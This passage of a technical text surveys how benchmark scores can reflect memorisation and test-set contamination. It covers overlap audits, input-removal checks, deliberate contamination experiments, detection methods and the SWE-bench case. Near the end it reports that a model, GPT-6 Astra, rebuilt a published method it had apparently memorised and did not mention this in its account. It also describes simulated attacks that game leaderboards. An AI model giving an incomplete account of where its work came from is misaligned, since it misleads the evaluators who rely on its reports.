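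Allouah and Duchi also simulated deliberate attacks on four language-model leaderboards, using up to 32,768 submissions. When the attacker could see a submission's score on each task unless an earlier submission had beaten it on every task, the attack produced a false winner in 95% of trials on average. When the attacker could see only new records for the overall score, the average fell to 49%. Ordinary researchers submit far less often and aren't trying to cheat, so the simulations show a weakness but don't measure how often it causes harm. However, generation benchmarks often report several metrics for several subsets, which is the kind of feedback the attack exploits.

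Public test sets can also end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found pre-trained models that could reproduce complete test questions and answers. A builder can reduce both problems by keeping the test references private, limiting submissions and holding back a second test set with different entities. The football league can also make a new test set each season from newly joined players.

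## Checking whether a score comes from memory

Many benchmarks use random splits made before anyone had checked for overlap between the training and test data. A reviewer usually can't re-split such a benchmark and retrain every model. But some useful checks need only the models' outputs and the training data, and others need only a few altered inputs.

### Scoring repeated and new questions separately

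The simplest check is to sort the test items by whether they overlap with the training data and report a score for each group. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) did this in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* for three sets of factual questions: Natural Questions (from Google searches), TriviaQA (from quiz websites) and WebQuestions (from search-engine suggestions). All three had random splits, and none contained exact duplicate questions.

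A program measured answer overlap by converting the answers to lower case, removing punctuation and articles, and counting the test questions that shared at least one accepted answer with a training question.

Lewis and colleagues used human judges to identify question overlap, because programs miss some paraphrases and accept some questions that aren't paraphrases. For 1,000 random test questions from each dataset, they listed up to 50 training questions whose answers matched, contained or were part of the test answer. Three experts then searched these lists for paraphrases with the same answer. Two people judged the same 100 questions and agreed 93% of the time.

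| Share of test questions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer occurs in training | 63.6% | 71.7% | 57.9% |
| Paraphrase occurs in training | 32.5% | 33.6% | 27.5% |

TriviaQA accepts 13.7 answers per question on average, compared with 1.2 for Natural Questions, so it has more chances of an answer match. Of 100 overlapping question pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two, as in "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

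The next table gives the percentage of questions that each system answered correctly. "Repeated" means the training set contains a paraphrase of the question, and "new answer" means no accepted answer appears in the training set. FiD, RAG and DPR search Wikipedia and answer from the passages they find. T5-11B and BART answer without documents, using only what is stored in their parameters.

| System | Natural Questions, repeated | Natural Questions, new answer | TriviaQA, repeated | TriviaQA, new answer | WebQuestions, repeated | WebQuestions, new answer |
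|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 71.3 | 34.5 | 87.5 | 42.8 | | |
| RAG | 70.7 | 24.8 | 82.7 | 29.2 | 81.0 | 21.1 |
| DPR | 69.4 | 19.3 | 80.4 | 31.6 | 74.1 | 22.2 |
| T5-11B | 77.2 | 9.4 | | | 82.1 | 22.0 |
| BART | 67.6 | 0.8 | 67.3 | 0.8 | 71.5 | 1.6 |
| Nearest question, by vectors | 69.4 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 0.0 |
| Nearest question, by words | 56.8 | 0.0 | 68.8 | 0.0 | 63.9 | 0.0 |

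Scores on new questions with familiar answers mostly fell in between. On Natural Questions, FiD got 48.3% of these right, T5-11B 22.2% and BART 10.2%.

Overall scores don't show how much of a model's accuracy comes from repeated questions. On the full Natural Questions test set, FiD scored 51.4%, T5-11B 36.6% and BART 26.5%. Repeated questions make up about a third of the test set, but they account for roughly 83% of BART's correct answers, 69% of T5-11B's and 45% of FiD's. T5-11B beat FiD on repeated questions, while FiD scored more than three times as high as T5-11B on questions with new answers.

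### Looking up the nearest training answer

The last two rows of the table show baselines that find the most similar training question and return its answer. One compares words, giving more weight to rare ones, and the other compares vectors from DPR's search component. Neither can produce an answer that isn't in the training data.

The vector version still scored 26.7% on Natural Questions overall and 28.9% on TriviaQA, slightly above BART's 26.5% and 26.7%, though it was a point behind on WebQuestions. BART's overall scores are therefore not evidence that it did more than look up old questions. The comparison doesn't prove that BART worked this way, but BART's near-zero scores on new answers make it plausible.

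The baselines are lookup programs that score 0% by design when there is no overlap, so their zeros are not evidence about trained models. Only these programs scored 0% in that case, although the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) cites the study as showing that many models do.

For data-to-text generation, a similar baseline could find the training input that shares the most facts with the test input and return the text paired with it. The comparison is only useful if the metric scores good texts higher than bad ones. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) showed that ROUGE-L can fail to do this on ELI5, a collection of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common, allowing gaps.

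| Method | ROUGE-L, validation questions |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| A random training answer | 16.2 |
| BART with DPR's search | 18.5 |
| The question copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest answer to the seven nearest training questions | 21.1 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

The lookup baseline beat two trained systems, but so did copying the question, which answers nothing. The researchers' own system outscored the human answers, although people comparing the two preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. A reviewer should therefore include a random training answer as a second baseline. If it scores about as well as the nearest training answer, the metric is probably rewarding style and length.

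### Counting copied outputs

A reviewer can also count how many outputs occur word for word in the training data. This count means little without the same count for the reference sentences. In WebSplit, 97% of one model's output sentences occurred in the training data, but so did 99% of the reference sentences.

*Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) reports how often T5-11B's answers to new questions in Natural Questions also occurred in training. The share was 63.2% for questions that recombine familiar parts and 53.3% for questions with an entity absent from the training questions. Based on Lewis and colleagues' figures, about 46% of the correct answers to new questions occur in training. The comparison is rough because the two studies grouped questions differently, but it suggests that T5-11B gave familiar answers too often.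 Liu and colleagues found that these answers often came from superficially similar training questions.

### Removing or scrambling the input

If a task depends on its input, a model that uses the input should do badly without it. Mucsányi and colleagues give the general rule that if altering the part of the input that matters doesn't lower performance much, the model is relying on something else. Aharoni and Goldberg ran an extreme version of this check when they fed repeated names to their WebSplit models.

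Krishna and colleagues tested whether their ELI5 system, then at the top of the public leaderboard, relied on the seven Wikipedia passages it retrieves to write each answer. When they replaced these with random Wikipedia paragraphs at test time, ROUGE-L fell only from 24.42 to 24.20. Because ROUGE-L is a poor metric for this task, they also asked people to compare the answers. In one setting, 40% of judgements favoured the answer written with the retrieved passages and 33% the one written with random passages. In another, more judgements favoured the answer written with random passages (37% to 31%).

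The system was evidently making little use of its documents, perhaps partly because the training and validation questions overlapped. For 300 validation questions, the researchers retrieved the seven most similar training questions and had three crowdworkers rate each pair. Of the 300, 81% had at least one paraphrase in training, and all had a training question on a similar topic. The crowdworkers' agreement was only fair, but the researchers checked the labels themselves. An automatic paraphrase detector missed much of this overlap, flagging only 46% of the same questions.

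It is less clear that the system was reciting answers to those paraphrased questions. Its ROUGE-L was 24.3 on questions with a paraphrase and 24.8 on the 53 without one, though the metric might have missed a real difference. The system may also have learned to ignore the retrieved passages for a reason other than memorisation, since the human answers in ELI5 shared little wording with them. Even with random passages, the model could explain how a Faraday cage protects electronics. It had been pre-trained only on books published before 1919, so it probably learned this from ELI5's training answers.

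Liu and colleagues got the opposite result with FiD on Natural Questions. Giving it random passages cut its accuracy from 53.1% to 3.6%. Even on repeated questions, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 5.1%, so FiD needed its passages there too. A high score on overlapping items can therefore come from a model that uses its input.

But testing a model only with irrelevant documents can underestimate how much it can answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six recent models on BrowseComp, a set of questions that should require long web searches. Without any search tools, the models answered 26.1% of the questions on average in at least one of four attempts, and the best, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5%. With a search tool whose collection contained none of the supporting documents, the average fell to 6.2% and MiniMax M2.5's score to 8.0%. The models could have ignored the irrelevant results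 and answered from memory, but they usually didn't.

The choice of replacement also affects how far performance drops. In *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks* (2021), the model GenBERT kept more than 56% of its predictions when each question came with a random passage. Its performance dropped much further when the passage contained no numbers, or when every question came with the same irrelevant passage. It is safest to try several replacements, and also to leave the input out if the model can run without it.

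### Shortcuts that aren't memory

A model can also do well on part of the input by using patterns unrelated to stored facts. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, scrambled either the questions or the passages in several datasets and measured how well models did with the part left intact. On SQuAD, where the answer is a span of the passage, a word-overlap score fell from 79.1 to 4.0 with only the question and to 14.8 with only the passage.

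The Children's Book Test gives a model 20 sentences of a story, then asks for a word missing from the next sentence. When the missing word was a preposition, a model that saw only the incomplete sentence was right 56.9% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the same kind of model that also saw the story. The model without the story had probably learned which prepositions fit which sentences, which is a skill, but not the one the test was supposed to measure. On a set of news questions about people, a model that saw the article but not the question got 52.2% right, compared with 67.0% for the model that saw both. Kaushik and Lipton thought the model without the question might have memorised facts about particular people.

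These results show what a dataset allows, but a model given the full input may work differently. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers took examples that a partial-input model got right and edited the part that model hadn't seen so that the correct label changed. Full-input models used the edited part even when the rest of the input pointed strongly to the old label.

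A low partial-input score isn't conclusive either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes two datasets built with a trivial pattern that is visible only in the full input. Partial-input models failed on them, but a model given the full input could use the pattern to get a perfect score without doing the task.

Benchmark builders now use input removal routinely, and it works well as a rough filter. *MGAL* (2026), a test of questions about long documents, reports that average accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.31 without the document. The models could still recall well-known facts, such as the 2030 target date for malaria, but mostly failed on details specific to the text. *RECON* (2026) tested three models on all 1,604 of its questions without documents and dropped the 190 that at least two models answered correctly. This filter depends on the three models tested, so a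 later model may be able to answer some of the remaining questions from memory.

### Why new items may simply be harder

A model may score lower on new items than on overlapping ones because the new items are harder for other reasons, so a gap in scores doesn't by itself prove memorisation. Lewis and colleagues noted that common answers, such as countries and famous people, are rarer among their questions with new answers.

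Suppose a model gets 90% of questions about well-known people right and 50% of questions about obscure people, whether or not the questions overlap with the training data. If 80% of the overlapping questions but only 20% of the new ones are about well-known people, the model will score 82% on the overlapping questions and 58% on the new ones, a 24-point gap caused entirely by the different mix of well-known and obscure people.

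Liu and colleagues looked for such differences in Natural Questions. FiD did better on common question patterns, such as "who plays X in Y", but repeated and new questions had a similar mix of common and rare patterns. Pattern frequency therefore couldn't explain the gap. Retrieval could explain part of it. For repeated questions, the top 20 passages contained the answer 89.5% of the time, compared with about 75% for new ones. When the researchers gave FiD one passage with the answer and otherwise random passages, its lead on repeated questions over questions with new entities shrank from 31 points to 20. (The search component had also trained on these questions, so better retrieval may itself be partly a result of overlap.)

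They also found that rarity doesn't always make a question harder. Among questions that recombined familiar parts, FiD did worse when the entities were common. Many of these questions were about countries, and the search returned plausible but wrong passages, such as one giving the number of farms in the United States instead of the number of farmers.

A reviewer should therefore measure the likely causes of difficulty and compare items that match on them. For question answering, these might be the entity's popularity, the relation and the type of answer. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA for this kind of analysis, because well-known entities dominate datasets such as Natural Questions. Its questions cover 16 relations and entities of widely varying popularity. In the example above, the gap would fall to zero if well-known people were compared only with each other.

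Human performance can serve as an overall measure of difficulty. *LiveBrowseComp* introduced 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. People using web search solved 31% of them and 30% of the older BrowseComp questions, but eleven models with search tools scored between 14 and 36 points lower on the new set. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The paper concludes that scores dropped because the models could no longer rely on stored knowledge.

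Memory is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't fully account for the individual scores. MiniMax M2.5 had answered almost twice as many old questions from memory as GLM 5.1, yet its score fell slightly less on the new set, by 32 points against 34. If memory explained the whole drop, MiniMax M2.5 should have lost more. Questions that are equally hard for people may still differ in difficulty for a model.

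### Testing the same items twice

A paired design, like SPOR's, avoids the matching problem by changing only the training data. The researcher trains one model on all the data and another without the examples that overlap with the test set. To keep the amount of training data equal, the researcher should remove the same number of unrelated examples from the first model's data.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines memorisation of a single training example in the same way. For a training set S containing the input xᵢ with label yᵢ, it is

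mem(i) = P(f_S(xᵢ) = yᵢ) − P(f_S∖i(xᵢ) = yᵢ),

where f_S is a model trained on all of S and f_S∖i is one trained without example i. The probabilities cover the randomness of training. If the model gets the example right 95% of the time after seeing it and 20% of the time otherwise, the value is 0.75. An easy example that the model would have got right anyway has a value near zero.

Paired scores are also more precise. Suppose that, of n test items, b are right only with the overlapping training data and c are right only without them. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is about

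√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With 1,000 items, b = 90 and c = 40, the gain is 5 percentage points with a 95% margin of 2.2. Comparing 80% on one set of 1,000 items with 75% on a different set would give a margin of 3.7. (If several items concern the same entity, the reviewer still has to group them.)

Retraining a model takes a lot of compute, and a reviewer may not have the training code. Pairing inputs takes less: the reviewer gives a trained model each question with and without its documents. This measures how much the documents help. But if the model is right both times, the test can't show whether it used the documents or its memory when it had both.

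### When memory is part of the task

T5-11B needs to recall stored facts to answer questions without documents, so evidence of recall is not a criticism of the model. Repeated questions still need a separate score, because they mostly test whether the model remembers the benchmark's training answers. Claims about how much else it knows must be based on the new questions.

Feldman argues that memorising rare examples can also improve performance on new ones. He imagines data made up of many small groups, such as photographs of particular bird species from particular angles. Many groups will have just one example in training, and if nothing else in the data predicts its label, the learner can only label it correctly by storing it. Storing it helps with new data if the group makes up about 1/n of all data, where n is the number of training examples, because more of its members will probably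 turn up later, but it is useless if the group is far rarer. A single example doesn't show which is the case, so the best policy is to store all such examples.

In the simplest version of his model, with correct labels, any learner's expected error is at least

opt + τ · E[k],

where opt is the lowest achievable error, k is the number of examples seen only once that the learner gets wrong, and τ is the average frequency of an item that has been seen exactly once. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 possible items and 50,000 samples, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples occur once, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common labels, a learner that fails to fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of roughly 15%.

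The proof concerns classification and assumes that rare groups together make up enough of the data to matter. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets, and that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

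By analogy, a data-to-text model may benefit from memorising some things and not others. If only one training text describes a ship's christening, memorising the phrase "was christened on" will help the model describe the next ship, but memorising the date won't, because the next ship has its own date.

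## When pre-training data may contain the test set

The splits described so far control only what a model learns from the benchmark's own examples. Even if a benchmark's builder keeps every fact about Alan Bean out of the training set, a model's pre-training data may include his Wikipedia biography, and perhaps the benchmark's test file too. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test material in a model's training data.

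How much a model gains depends on what it has read. For the test input (Alan Bean, birthDate, 1932-03-15), there are several possibilities:

| Material in the pre-training data | Example | What the model could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The input and its reference text | The released test file | Repeat the reference |
| The reference text alone | A web page that quotes the sentence | Repeat the sentence, if the name is enough of a cue |
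| The input alone | Bean's entry in DBpedia | Recall the date, but not the wording |
| A paraphrase of the pair | A reworded copy in another dataset | Write something close to the reference |
| Only the fact | A biography that mentions his birthday | Supply the date without using the input |

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds fragments of solutions, records of discussions and synthetic data to the list, and points out that removing exact copies of test questions does not remove any of these. Pre-trained models have almost certainly seen the facts in WebNLG, because DBpedia takes them from Wikipedia.

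### Good texts from shuffled facts

In *Investigating Pretrained Language Models for Graph-to-Text Generation*, Ribeiro, Schmitt and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several sizes of T5 and BART on the 2017 WebNLG data. T5-large set a record with 59.7 BLEU on the whole test set. It scored 64.7 on categories in the fine-tuning data and 53.7 on new ones.

They then tested whether such a model needs its input to show how the facts are connected. An input normally marks each subject, relation and object. For T5-small, they replaced these markers with a neutral separator and shuffled all the labels, in both training and test inputs. The facts (Arrabbiata sauce, country, Italy) and (Italy, capital, Rome) might become the list "Rome, Italy, country, Arrabbiata sauce, capital, Italy", which doesn't show what Rome is the capital of. They repeated the experiment on AMR, where the input is a diagram of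 a sentence's meaning, and on AGENDA, where the model writes the abstract of a scientific paper.

| Dataset | BLEU, labels in order | BLEU, labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 63.41 | 61.54 |
| AGENDA | 19.86 | 19.08 |
| AMR | 36.83 | 15.56 |

Shuffling the input lowered the model's score by less than 2 BLEU points on WebNLG, compared with 21 on AMR. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the model matched the names in the shuffled list with sentences it had seen in pre-training or fine-tuning. WebNLG's sentences mostly state common knowledge, while AMR's are more specific and harder to predict.

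Recall isn't the only possible explanation, though. Many shuffled lists have just one sensible reading. A person who had never heard of arrabbiata could put this one back in order, because sauces don't have capitals. AMR's diagrams are also more complex than WebNLG's. The WebNLG scores in the table are probably for familiar categories, since T5-small scored 65.05 on those and 56.34 overall. Nearly all the subjects and objects in those categories also occur in WebNLG's training data, so any facts the model recalled could have come from fine-tuning. The experiment is good evidence that a model can score well on WebNLG without input that shows how the facts fit together, but weak evidence that it does so by recalling facts from pre-training.

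False inputs give a more direct sign of recall. Given the false claim that the United States is part of Amarillo, Texas, both versions of T5-small wrote that Amarillo is part of the United States. But the test used only a few handmade examples, and the version trained on ordered labels reproduced another false claim, that the United States is part of California.

### How much exposure to the test pair adds

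Researchers can measure score inflation directly by adding test items to the training data on purpose. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) did this for machine translation with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, each trained on 325 billion tokens.

They first had to remove existing contamination. They searched their public training data for runs of eight tokens from the test sets, and dropped any test example whose longest match covered more than 70% of its source sentence or translation. This removed 681 of 10,172 examples from the 2023 WMT translation tests and 900 of 3,036 from FLORES, a multilingual test set.

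After training a clean model, they continued training intermediate versions of it with test examples mixed in. They varied the number of copies (1, 10 or 100), when they added them, and whether the model saw the source sentence, the translation or both.

Training on both together raised scores by up to about 9 BLEU points for the smaller model and up to 30 for the larger one. Real improvement in translation can't explain most of this, because the gains were up to 26 points smaller on average on the 2024 WMT tests, which the researchers had kept out of training.

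Training on only the source or only the translation had small and inconsistent effects. Training on both as separate texts in different places inflated scores more than training on the translation alone, but less than training on the pair together. A stray copy of a WebNLG reference text might therefore inflate scores little, though the translation results may not carry over to WebNLG. A German sentence and its English translation often share few words, whereas a WebNLG text repeats the names in its input, which makes the input a much better cue for the text.

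The model also needed some existing ability. A hundred copies of the Yoruba test examples did not raise the larger model's BLEU score, which was 1.4 without them and 1.3 with them. The researchers had deliberately included no Yoruba in the rest of the training data.

The timing of exposure also mattered. In German-to-English translation, early exposure to 100 copies inflated scores by about 70 BLEU points, but this shrank to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. Spreading the copies through training caused no spike but left scores most inflated at the end. This is probably closest to real contamination, since developers usually shuffle their data. Kocyigit and colleagues had the resources to test only one starting point and one data order for each model, so they put more weight on averages than on results for particular languages.

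### How models store facts and texts

The effect of training on the facts alone is harder to test, because nobody knows how often a real fact appeared in a large model's training data. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models on invented facts. They distinguish three kinds of memorisation. Verbatim memorisation means that a model can reproduce a text word for word. Factual memorisation means that it can use information from the text in a new setting, such as answering a question. Stylistic memorisation means that it imitates the form of the text with different content.

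The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write a structured fact sheet about each. GPT-4o then used each sheet to write documents in five styles, such as news articles and encyclopedia entries, and wrote questions about the documents. The multiple-choice tests included only questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without seeing the document. The researchers then trained several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text.

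With enough repetition, the models could reproduce the last 50 tokens of the training documents exactly, but they almost never did this for documents left out of training. Well before that point, they had become better at multiple-choice questions about the invented events, without training on any of the questions. Larger models improved more. A model can therefore score higher on a benchmark after training on text that contains the relevant facts, even if it has never seen the test items.

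Models trained on repeated fact sheets memorised them almost completely, but their accuracy on the questions improved the least. Training on the varied documents improved it more, which suggests that a dozen different articles about Alan Bean might help a model more than many copies of his database entry.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to attribute a gain to particular facts. In one version, Kirchenbauer and colleagues excluded all documents on one third of the events from training. Accuracy on questions about those events still rose almost as much as for the events in training. The models may have learned what kinds of events GPT-4o tends to invent, or the events may have overlapped. Without the held-out events, the whole improvement would have looked like memorisation. Tests for memorised facts about real entities need a similar comparison group.

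### Reworded test items

In a study of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded problems can raise scores about as much as training on exact copies. To measure how common such problems are, they searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3, using a 1% sample of the pre-training text and all the data from later stages. They found at least one equivalent item for 76% of the CodeForces programming problems and for every MBPP problem.

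Standard filters missed most of the equivalent items. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the filters that several developers had published, and the best one removed only 6.5% of the equivalent CodeForces items. Together, the filters removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

Audits based on shared words can find much less contamination. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) looked for 13-word sequences from 12 benchmarks in samples from four text collections. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items matched in any sample, which shows only that there are few close copies. The two results don't conflict, because they cover mostly different benchmarks and use very different definitions of a match.

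The high figure also needs careful interpretation, because Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as equivalent if it sets the same task or a more general one. MBPP's problems are short exercises, such as flattening a nested list, which a large collection of code will naturally contain. Practising them is an ordinary way to learn programming. When the team trained Olmo 3 on reworded MBPP problems, its accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, rose from 55% to 67%. That gain looks more like improved programming skill than recall of leaked answers.

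They also tested a realistic level of exposure. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are equivalent to any given MBPP problem, and used the same rate for MuSR, which had no equivalents in the data they searched. They reworded half of MuSR's problems and mixed the results into 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10–11 percentage points higher on the other half of MuSR than models trained without the reworded problems. For Olmo 3, more than half of the gap arose because the model trained without the reworded problems got worse after the fifth pass.

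Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found the opposite for small models. They pre-trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test set of 5,000 competition problems. Up to about ten copies barely changed the scores, but at around a hundred the models solved nearly every problem. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less, no better than that of uncontaminated models.

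These models couldn't already solve competition problems, so they could only recite answers. The exposure was also extreme, since a hundred copies of MATH come to about 140 million tokens, or 2% of the largest model's training text. Spiesberger and colleagues used models with at least 7 billion parameters that could already solve many MuSR problems. A more capable model can probably learn something general from a test item, so rewording the test would no longer bring the score back down, and contamination would be harder to recognise.

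### Does contamination fade?

Test items that a model saw early in training may have little effect by the end. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) tested this with MBPP and GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. They continued pre-training four models (0.5 to 4 billion parameters) on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of each test set in the first 2 billion. The contaminated models' scores jumped at once, then fell to about the same level as those of clean models.

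The advantage returned when the researchers trained the models further on the benchmarks' training sets, which contained no test items. With one exception, the contaminated models then scored more than 2 percentage points higher than the clean ones, and in one case 4 points higher. After ordinary fine-tuning, the gap appeared only on the contaminated benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and a program rewards correct answers, a smaller gap also appeared on HumanEval and on GSM-Plus, an altered version of GSM8K.

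These gaps are small, and the margins of error don't include variation between training runs. Still, a developer who checks for contamination only after pre-training could miss it. The finding also matters for data-to-text generation, because fine-tuning a pre-trained model on WebNLG might bring back whatever the model had memorised from the test set.

Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their most contaminated models on MATH's training problems, the models became worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because they forgot them. Extra pre-training on fresh text also diluted the contamination. But the effect of heavy repetition lasts longer. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted benchmark questions between 4 and 144 times early in a training run. Most of the effect faded, but for questions repeated 144 times it remained statistically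 significant even after several times as much further training.

### Looking for traces of the test set

A reviewer with access to the training data can search it for word sequences from the test items. This search misses paraphrases and translations, and it can also flag harmless overlap. For example, a question that quotes Wikipedia will match the article even if the answer appears nowhere near the quoted text. Kocyigit and colleagues treated a translation example as contaminated if either the source or the target text matched, which is sensible for cleaning a test set. But they found that exposure to only one of the two had little effect, so the share of examples flagged would overstate how much contamination inflates scores.

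Most developers don't release their training data, so outsiders have to test the model itself. The simplest test is to give it the beginning of a test item and see whether it produces the rest word for word. Short, factual sentences are unsuitable because a model that has learned Alan Bean's birthday elsewhere can finish "Alan Bean was born on March" without having seen WebNLG. Even a long match isn't conclusive. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that recent work has found models can complete parts of texts they were never explicitly trained on. A reviewer should therefore try the same test on similar items written after the model's training cutoff.

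A failed completion is also weak evidence that the test set is clean. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, a single copy of MATH in the pre-training data made the reference solutions easier for almost every model to predict, but even ten copies hardly raised the number of problems solved. Longer solutions were harder to reproduce. The most contaminated models solved up to 40 times fewer problems when they picked each token at random according to its probability than when they always took the most likely token, so a completion test should always take the most likely token.

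Another approach, proposed by Oren and colleagues in 2023, looks for a preference for the order in which a test set was published. If the order of the examples is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should have no reason to find that order more likely than any other. The reviewer calculates the probability the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for m random orders. If k of the shuffled files are at least as probable as the original, the chance of so strong a preference arising by luck is

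p = (k + 1) / (m + 1).

With 99 shuffles, none of them as probable as the original, p is 0.01.

This test controls false alarms well, but only if the order is arbitrary. If a file lists all the astronauts before all the airports, its published order is easier for any model to predict than a shuffled one. The test also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. It can miss contamination if the examples appeared separately in the training data, since there was then no order to memorise. In Kocyigit and colleagues' experiment, test examples scattered among other training data still inflated the scores.

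*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) uses another sign of exposure. Giving a model a few examples from a dataset usually helps it predict the next one, but helps less if the model was trained on that dataset. The method still detected contamination when the benchmark had been reworded. But among datasets the models weren't trained on, those most closely related to the training data got the highest contamination scores. It may be hard to detect paraphrases without also falsely flagging related text.

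All these tests look for exposure. None of them measures how much it raised the score.

### The case of SWE-bench

Software repair shows how hard that last step can be. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from public Python projects. A model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

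OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a problem's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check for leaks and reviewed the strongest cases by hand.

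Flaws in the tests increased the advantage of having memorised the solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its older models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark). Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. A good programmer would fail those tests, but a model that remembered the original fix could pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced an option missing from the problem description.

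This is strong evidence of exposure. But OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model could recite, or compare scores on those problems with scores on the rest, so readers can't tell from the report how much the published scores were inflated.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Its later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best scores on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. If the 80.3% score and the 30% estimate are both right, the best model passed at least a third of the broken problems. This isn't necessarily a sign of memorisation, because some of those problems have tests that are too lenient.

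### New, private and unsolved tests

The most direct remedy is to test the model on data that didn't exist when it was trained. Data-to-text generation suits this well because weather services and sports leagues publish new records every day. Kasner and Dušek released a tool in 2024 that collects such data. The football league could likewise test a model on the results of last weekend's matches.

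New records may describe teams and players that already appear in a model's pre-training data, so the builder still has to decide whether the claim is about new facts or new entities. New data also need new reference texts or human judges, and they soon stop being new because later models may be trained on them.

The research group Epoch AI faced this problem when it tested whether AI systems can invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The group chose a recent method, in which a model learns from its own mistakes, and asked two models that had never read about it to come up with something as good. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the method's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved none that held up.

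Before the group finished writing up the results, newer models came out whose training data probably included the paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method. It never mentioned the method in its account of the work, but it had searched the code it was given for the method's abbreviation. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorisation. Someone who saw only the score and Astra's account might have thought it had invented the approach itself.

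Even so, Astra didn't match the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. A model that knew the method still had to make it work, so contamination changed what the test measured from inventing a method to carrying one out, which was still hard.

Builders can also keep a test set private. For GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts wrote the tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade the results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies that use the research questions of unpublished papers, so no answer is available to leak. Private tests cost more, and outsiders can't check them for faulty items. This matters because many faults can survive expert review, as SWE-bench shows. Private items can also leak when people send them to models that other companies run.

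If a test set has to be public, its builder can put it in a password-protected file and include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to remove the file from their training data. The string only helps if developers search for it, and it doesn't help them find paraphrases of the test items. To detect contamination from paraphrases, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark that tests the same ability. A gain on one but not the other suggests contamination if the model does clearly better than chance on both. Their comparison for MuSR did not meet this condition, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on a test where guessing would score about 24%.

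A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. If it proves a mathematical conjecture that has been open for a century, its training data can't have contained the proof. The model may well recall techniques from earlier papers, as human mathematicians do, but it has to combine them into something new.

One such success would prove that a system can go beyond stored answers, but measuring how often it does so requires a list of problems fixed in advance. If a model solved 90 of 1,000 listed problems, its success rate would be 9%, though that figure would depend heavily on how hard the problems were.

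In data-to-text generation, the closest equivalent to an unsolved problem is a record whose values nobody could have known when the model was trained, such as the score of a match that hadn't been played. It isn't an exact equivalent, because people already know how to write a text such as a footballer's profile.

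## Replacing real entities with swapped or invented ones

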